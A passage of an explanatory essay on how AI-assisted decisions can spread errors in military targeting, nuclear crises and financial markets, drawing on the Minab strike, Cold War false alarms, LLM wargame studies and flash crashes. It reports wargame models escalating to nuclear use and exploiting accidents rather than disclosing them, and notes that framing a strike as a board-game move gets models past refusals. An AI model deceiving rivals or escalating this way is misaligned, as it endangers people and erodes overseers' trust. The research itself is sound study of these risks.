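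People had several chances to correct the mistake. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. Cohen's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency" at the start of the war, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. These warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team assessed the site before the strike.

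AI's role is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human one and was unlikely to have come from new technology. The Times also reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, by September, people involved in the internal review had told Bloomberg that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack that day. They also said that some Central Command staff had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

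These accounts are compatible. People created the false label and failed to correct it, and Maven then passed it on as a recommendation. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. It is unknown whether Claude ever processed the site, whether anyone did the optional vetting, or whether the staff would have caught the mistake without Maven. The last question matters most for the warning about AI. It is plausible but so far unproven that the staff missed the mistake because they trusted the software.

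*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary of the Bloomberg investigation in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on the software for a check that Palantir considered the military's job. A more capable system could make such misunderstandings more common, because people would have better reason to assume that it had detected any flaws.

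The military can be to blame for the strike even if it was an error. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military failed to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Approval at speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Critics worried that software can propose targets faster than people can check that it has identified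 them correctly.

A rough calculation supports them. If a proper check of one target takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 2,000 hours of work, or about 167 trained reviewers on 12-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, and Cooper's statement would be true of either. Trained reviewers may also be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

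Speed does not explain everything that went wrong at Minab. A naval base stays in one place, so an army can check it months or years before a war. The Decoder reports that the building was reviewed several times and that nobody updated the database. A slower campaign would have given officers more time to act on warnings about old data, but by itself it would not have connected the analyst's note to the database. The critics' point is stronger for mobile targets, such as missile launchers and people, which an army often has to identify and attack within minutes.

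### Whether AI spares civilians

Supporters of military AI can use the same case to argue for using more of it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more information than human analysts. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this.

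People working without modern AI also have a poor record of choosing targets, so an AI system would not have to be perfect to do better. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting air strike killed three people. Lawfare describes a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, including seven children, after the military misidentified them.

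There is little direct evidence that AI identifies targets better than humans do, and some evidence that it does worse. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what the best current ones can do. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the news site Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He still wants more autonomy in drones, and thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open.

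Results from actual strikes are even harder to interpret. After US strikes in Iraq in early 2024, a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Reports put the number of civilians killed at up to three, and the US military later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars, which identified the victim as a 20-year-old student. These figures don't show whether more or fewer people would have died if analysts had identified the targets without Maven.

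Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but, he argues, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can test that claim for cars by counting crashes per mile. To test a similar claim for strikes, they would need to compare how often strikes with and without AI hit the wrong target, among targets of similar difficulty, but armies do not publish those figures. Albergotti adds that automation allows more strikes, so it could cause deadly errors at scale.

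The case for using AI to check a list of targets is stronger than the case for using it to produce one. A false positive from a system that looks for combatants marks a civilian as a target, while one from a system that looks for civilians on an existing list sends a real target back for a second look. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites are civilian, and that a checking system spots 90% of those while raising a false alarm about 5% of the others. Staff would have to re-examine about 59 sites instead of 1,000, and could remove nine of the ten mistakes.

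Since the Minab strike, US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Better checking could well save lives, but only if commanders act on the warnings it produces. Cohen's sources say that the database already held warnings about old intelligence before Minab, and that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway.

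## How AI advice could turn a crisis into a war

A mistake about a rival's intentions can do much wider damage than a mistake about a target, because the rival responds to whatever the mistaken side does next. A mistake about a target does most of its damage where the missile lands.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Northland and Southland, are in a dispute over a strait. Northland moves some missile launchers out of their shelters for an unannounced exercise, and a Southland satellite photographs them. Southland's decision-support system compares the images with past cases and rates an attack as 70% likely. It recommends scattering Southland's bombers across many airfields so that a first strike could not destroy them all, and the president agrees. But Northland would also expect Southland to scatter its bombers shortly before attacking, so Northland's own system recommends arming the launchers.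 When Northland does so, Southland's satellites photograph real preparations for war, which seem to confirm its system's mistaken estimate.

Each decision also gets less time than the one before. Say Southland took an hour over its first decision and Northland took half an hour to reply. If the time keeps halving, the sixth decision gets less than two minutes, and the whole exchange ends within two hours, however many rounds it has.

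Each recommendation in this story could be the best one available to the side that receives it. People have reasoned their way into similar escalations without computers. AI could make such an escalation more likely by misreading the first signal, by stating a guess as a number so that it seems more certain than it is, or by shortening the time each side takes to reply.

### False missile warnings

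In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. The same false picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber force, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

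An aide, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

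A month earlier, Odom had received a false report of a missile fired from a submarine off Oregon. It made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In June 1980, a NORAD computer began putting 2s in place of 0s in its routine messages about missile launches, which then reported 2 missiles and later 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip.

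The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alarm and complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by raising their own, setting off a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that there could be more false alarms but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive, that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been in a serious crisis.

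The Soviet Union had a false alarm of its own when its relations with the United States were very bad. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the early-warning bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he later explained that a real attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

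To put numbers on Petrov's reasoning, suppose that only one real attack in 100 would start with as few as five missiles, but that half of all malfunctions would show so few. Five missiles would then be 50 times as likely in a malfunction as in an attack, so an officer who had thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of an attack to about 2%. Software that only checks whether a flash looks like a rocket engine cannot make this inference. A current LLM probably could, if only because so many people have written about Petrov, but the next false alarm may require an argument that nobody has written down.

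It's less certain that Petrov prevented a war, as his admirers often say he did. That would be true only if Soviet leaders had been willing to launch on a warning alone, before any missile had landed.

In both 1979 and 1983, people had a second, independent source of information and enough time to consult it. An AI system that compared every sensor within seconds might have ended the 1979 alarm before anyone woke Brzezinski. But such a system would be dangerous if a state used the time saved to act sooner instead of checking more.

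### Flash war

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the extreme case a flash war, in which automated forces react to one another so quickly that a clash escalates before their leaders can follow it. He took the idea from flash crashes, in which trading programs respond to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too far, but Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar.

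Two navies might operate robot boats in the same strait. The first programs its boats to jam any radar that locks on to them, and the second programs its boats to fire at anything that jams them. Both rules make sense as self-defence. One night, a boat from the second navy locks its radar on to a boat from the first by mistake. If each reaction takes two seconds, the jamming starts after two seconds, the second navy fires after four, and the first returns fire after six. An officer who needs half a minute to understand the first message will learn of the battle after it is over. Neither navy could have found the problem in testing, because each keeps its rules secret from the other.

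A state may see this danger and still automate. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that countries whose rivals use machines that decide badly but quickly "have to go faster to keep up."

The comparison with markets is imperfect because a sell order takes effect almost at once, whereas ships, aircraft and troops need minutes or days to reach a fight. That delay gives leaders time to hold back the rest of their forces. A flash war is easiest to imagine in cyberspace or where weapons are already within range of one another. A battle between robot boats might kill nobody, which would make it easier for both governments to back down. A more likely danger is that leaders wake up to find boats sunk and have to handle the crisis without a clear idea of who started the fighting.

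None of this requires superhuman AI, since the boats in the example follow two simple rules. A more capable system might recognise that the radar had locked on by accident and hold its fire. Researchers have used wargames to test whether today's models show that kind of restraint.

### Language models in simulated crises

In the 2024 study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had five LLMs run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave LLMs and national-security experts the same simulated US–China crisis, with no nuclear options. The LLMs' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when details of the scenario changed.

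In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer and more elaborate game. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an action and separately chose the one it would take, which could be different. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time.

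Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as a nuclear-level action. The program told the model that chose the action about the accident, but showed its rival only the resulting action. If the chance of an accident is 10% per action, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. A model could have told its rival the truth in a public statement, but in some cases the models looked for a way to benefit from the accident instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

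In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 16 games (76%), at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

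Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it was so restrained that it lost all four matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and reached the level of nuclear use every time. In one of these, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won.

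The other models misread GPT-5.2. On the second-to-last turn of another game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game. Claude had based its forecast on GPT-5.2's long record of restraint, which stopped being a good guide as the deadline approached.

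### The same question, asked five times

A model's results in a game depend on the rules, the rival's moves and luck as well as the model's judgment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses separate questions instead. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a think tank) and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

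In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat, and every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers.

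When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. The answers were not random, though. At least four of the five agreed on 67% of prompts, and even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two staff officers could ask it the same question and bring their commander very different advice.

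A model that answers consistently is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

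### How much the rules decide

Payne's widely reported 95% is the share of games in which at least one move reached the level of nuclear use. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10% chance of reaching that level, 96% of games would include at least one such move. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, puts the actual share at no more than 11% of moves, even for the most aggressive model. Payne's category also seems to include some threats, because two of the steps above a limited nuclear strike are threats against cities. On three occasions, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a few of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear strike.

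The same post objects that the accidents in Payne's simulations could only escalate a crisis. There were 46 of them, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, though one of those actions was a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Gemini chose the third all-out war deliberately.

Payne's scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, a concession earned nothing, and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks in the same turn. Some scenarios encouraged escalation too. In one, players were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, because the deadlines came with different scenarios. The finding that models never gave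 way is weaker than it sounds, since a good player would seldom have given way under these rules.

League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspected that the game itself caused the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let AI players write their own moves and set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the finding is tentative.

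Panda and Reddie (2026) have a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They point out that LLMs learn about nuclear strategy from texts that contain far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

If League and Dawson are right, the models may be less aggressive than the headlines suggested, but the risk remains because a government might give an instruction like "Settle the dispute on our terms." That objective is misspecified, since it leaves out how much the government would sacrifice to avoid a nuclear war, which a human adviser would take for granted.

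Presenting a decision as a game can also change whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same choice was a move in a board game. Launching was always the winning move, yet some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Results from games may therefore overstate how often a model would recommend a strike if asked directly. They also show how easily a user can get past a refusal, and military planners have ordinary reasons to describe a decision as an exercise.

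Fixed options leave out much of what diplomats do. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the subjects in the benchmark, the models' alternatives were mostly combinations of the listed options or had conditions attached, such as diplomacy with force in reserve. Reviewers could match most of them to an original option, so the fixed options probably distorted the escalation results only moderately.

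People escalate in wargames too. League and Dawson note that games, unlike real life, give human players a strong bias towards action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites the scholar John Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted games encourage escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human and moral costs. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same game or answer the same questions, so their results cannot show that LLMs are more dangerous than human advisers. Lamparth and colleagues did compare LLMs with people, but their study used much older models and did not involve nuclear weapons.

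Simple changes may also make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral 7B, and tested several such changes. One lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, and the others added a few dozen words to its instructions. Elbaum and Panter scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack and averaged the results over ten runs.

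| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to plan ways to avoid unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear attacks stopped altogether. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. They chose a model with little safety training to make the test hard, and the improvement is impressively large. But the score doesn't measure whether the advice was good. A country that gave up its territory without a fight would score very well, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge not tracking whether countries achieved their goals. A few dozen words cut escalation by more than half, so other words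 might raise it just as easily, perhaps without the user noticing.

### Advice and command

Payne's models were in command, so whatever they chose happened. But he writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of them. A partial exception is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War for use if an attack killed its leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, it would have let a few officers in a bunker launch the country's missiles, though this seems to have left the last step to people.

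The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model only gave advice. The misreadings are more relevant, because staffs may ask an LLM to judge what a rival will do next. The inconsistent answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark are also more relevant, because the models there were advisers from the start.

An adviser can do a great deal of harm without giving an order. Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had no authority to launch anything in 1979. If the third call had come two minutes later, he would have been telling Carter that the attack was real and that Carter had to retaliate, and Carter would have had a few minutes to decide. Carter might have refused, or asked for confirmation himself. A president in that position today might also get advice from an AI system that had been right about every earlier alarm.

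Researchers know little about how much weight leaders would give such advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the cadets less prone to automation bias. It presents this as early evidence that training can help, but warns that military procedures could still call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark included a human decision-maker who received a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues list that as future work.

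A rule that people must decide on nuclear use also doesn't cover most of the steps that lead up to it. In November 1979, fighters and the president's command aircraft took off without a decision by the president. Officers can put forces on alert, scatter bombers or move launchers with much less authority than a nuclear strike requires, and the advice behind those orders gets much less scrutiny. A rival's satellites will still detect the moves.

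## How trading errors grow and spread through markets

A trading firm's mistake reaches other firms through prices. When its system sells an asset it should have kept, the price falls, and everyone else who owns it loses money, at least on paper. Some of them may then have to sell as well. How far the damage spreads can depend more on how other firms respond than on how bad the first mistake was.

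### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, but most of the damage stayed within the firm. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. In October 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, issued an order explaining what went wrong.

Knight's router took large orders from the rest of the firm, split them into small ones and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was meant to send small orders until a counter showed that they added up to the large one. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

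In July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg.

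The router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks before it stopped. By then it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Knight lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but no software enforced it.

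The staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to start Power Peg too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. An AI agent that read them might have prevented the whole loss, so the Knight case also supports using more AI, at least for monitoring.

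The orders moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the other firms' systems did not have the same fault. They took the other side of Knight's bad trades, and much of Knight's loss became their profit. Within a week, a group of investors had put in $400 million to keep Knight in business, and the market as a whole carried on.

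### The selling loop

The outcome is different if a fall in price forces other owners to sell. Many funds buy shares with borrowed money, and their lenders cap the loan at a fraction of the shares' value. Say a group of funds owns $1,000 million of one company's shares and owes $800 million, which is exactly the lenders' limit of 80%. A faulty system at another firm then dumps the same shares, and the price drops by 2%.

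The funds' shares are now worth $980 million, so they may borrow no more than $784 million, which is $16 million less than they owe. They have to sell $80 million of shares to get back to the limit, rather than $16 million, because selling also leaves them with fewer shares to borrow against. After the sale, they have $900 million of shares and $720 million of loans. But the sale pushes the price down further, which puts the funds over the limit again, so they sell more.

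How far the loop goes depends on how many buyers there are. In a liquid market, where people can sell a lot without moving the price much, it soon dies out.

| Price drop per $100 million of sales | First forced sale | Second forced sale | All forced sales | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80m | $29m | about $120m | 3.2% |
| 2% | $80m | $58m | about $230m | 6.5% |
| 3% | $80m | $86m | about $440m | 14% |

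In the last row, the second forced sale is bigger than the first, and the price settles only after the funds have sold nearly half their shares. A market's conditions can change from those in the top row to those in the bottom row while the price is falling. Dealers who see a price dropping and don't know why tend to offer less or wait until they find out.

The dealers' caution, the lenders' limit and the funds' sales are all reasonable. The only error in the chain is the first one, but the price falls about seven times as far as that error alone would have moved it. Making the other participants more capable wouldn't necessarily help. A superhuman trading system at one of the funds would be bound by the same loan agreement, and if it predicted that the other funds would have to sell, it would have reason to sell before them.

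Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes two kinds of trader in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Some look for mispriced assets, and others try to predict who will buy and sell next. The second kind will sell an asset that is already too cheap if they expect more selling. Hall worries that AI systems trained to trade this way could learn to amplify shocks because doing so is profitable.

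### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 a similar loop ran through the US stock market in minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, published a joint report on it that September. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against further falls.

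The company used an algorithm that aimed to make its sales 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. On an earlier occasion, it had used both human traders and algorithms that factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time it took about 20 minutes. The algorithm's objective was misspecified because it left out the price the company would get for the contracts, which the company presumably cared about a great deal.

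The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid large holdings. They soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell, often to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

This trading made the algorithm sell more, because each contract counted towards volume every time it changed hands. If 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, the algorithm sells 9% of that, or 900. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

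The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Buy orders waiting in that market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and afterwards the price steadied and began to climb.

By then the fall had spread to individual shares. Many dealers' systems had shut down automatically because prices were moving so much, and staff were checking whether the data were wrong. So few genuine bids were left that some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which dealers had never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The Dow Jones index was down by almost 1,000 points at its lowest, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*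 (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts the value that briefly vanished at nearly $1 trillion. Most prices had recovered by 3 pm.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, immediately disputed this account of the causes. It said that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the seller sold more than half of them while the price was rising. The second point is a good one, but the first is weaker because so much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The high-frequency firms never held more than a few thousand contracts combined, while the algorithm had sold about 35,000 by 2:45.

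High-frequency trading firms have also taken much of the blame for the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade from that day and found that these firms did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This evidence suggests that they didn't start the crash or do much to stop it, and that people who had counted on them for liquidity had misunderstood their role.

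In 2015 US prosecutors offered another explanation for the crash when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had been spoofing the E-mini market by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. But he had switched off his program minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that he was unlikely to have caused the crash. If he did contribute, the crash resulted from misuse as well as error.

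There may be no single cause. Nervous traders, a careless instruction and dealers willing to take on only limited positions could each have been harmless without the others. Experts were still arguing about the cause years later, even though the programs were simple and investigators had a nearly complete record of the trades. Events in a market full of LLM agents could be harder to explain, although the agents might leave written reasons for their trades.

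### Why capable models may fail together

An AI system with any grasp of markets would probably have noticed that prices were collapsing and slowed its selling. In that respect, more capable trading systems should make a repeat of the 2010 crash less likely. But Ross and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warn that capable models may think so much alike that they make the same mistake at the same time.

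Markets can usually absorb many individual mistakes. If a thousand traders misjudge a company independently, some pay too much and others too little, and the effects on the price largely cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together in proportion. Suppose there are *N* agents, each agent's error has variance *s*², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is *r*.

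The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *N* variances, each equal to *s*², plus *N*(*N* − 1) terms for the pairs, which average *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

variance = (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *rs*²

The first term shrinks as agents join the market. The second does not depend on *N* at all, so it sets a floor that no number of agents can lower. With *s*² = 1, the figures are:

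| Agents (*N*) | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.5 are thus about as good as two independent ones. That correlation is realistic, at least for the models Ross and colleagues tested. A single model had a variance of 0.021 on their scale, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of just under 0.5. Wang and Saxena cite a result in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were about as good as 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, their errors had a correlation of nearly 0.7.

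To test whether correlation rises with capability, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap could explain, since trading on that gap pushes the price towards the right level, and compared what was left.

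More capable pairs of models had more similar leftovers. This held whether the researchers measured capability with a test of general knowledge and reasoning or with a ranking based on people's votes. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If that is right, a regulator can't assume banks are safe from one another's mistakes just because they buy from different AI companies.

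However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect a large part of the result. The leftovers also may not be errors, because they include a model's reactions to the price trend and to the analysts, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge can be well reasoned. Two strong models may agree because both interpreted the analysts correctly.

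Research outside finance also suggests that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33% agreement on a question with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

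Ross and colleagues do not settle why this happens. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies tune them to please similar human judges. Competition between investors could add to the effect. Hall imagines an AI trader that outperforms people for years in a calm market. Money flows to it, its human rivals leave the business, and once everyone agrees on the best kind of model, nobody has a reason to pay for a different one. He thinks people's limitations help keep markets stable, because traders who can each take in only a little of the information form different views.

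Hall saw something similar in the 1990s with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its partners. It seemed so much cleverer than its competitors that banks rushed to hire mathematicians and copy its trades. As more traders competed for the same small profits, they had to borrow more to keep up their returns. A financial crisis in Russia in 1998 then nearly destroyed the fund, and the Federal Reserve had to organise a rescue. Hall expects AI traders to be more correlated than human traders, but he calls this an intuition and allows that they might turn out to be as diverse as people.

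### The same news for everyone

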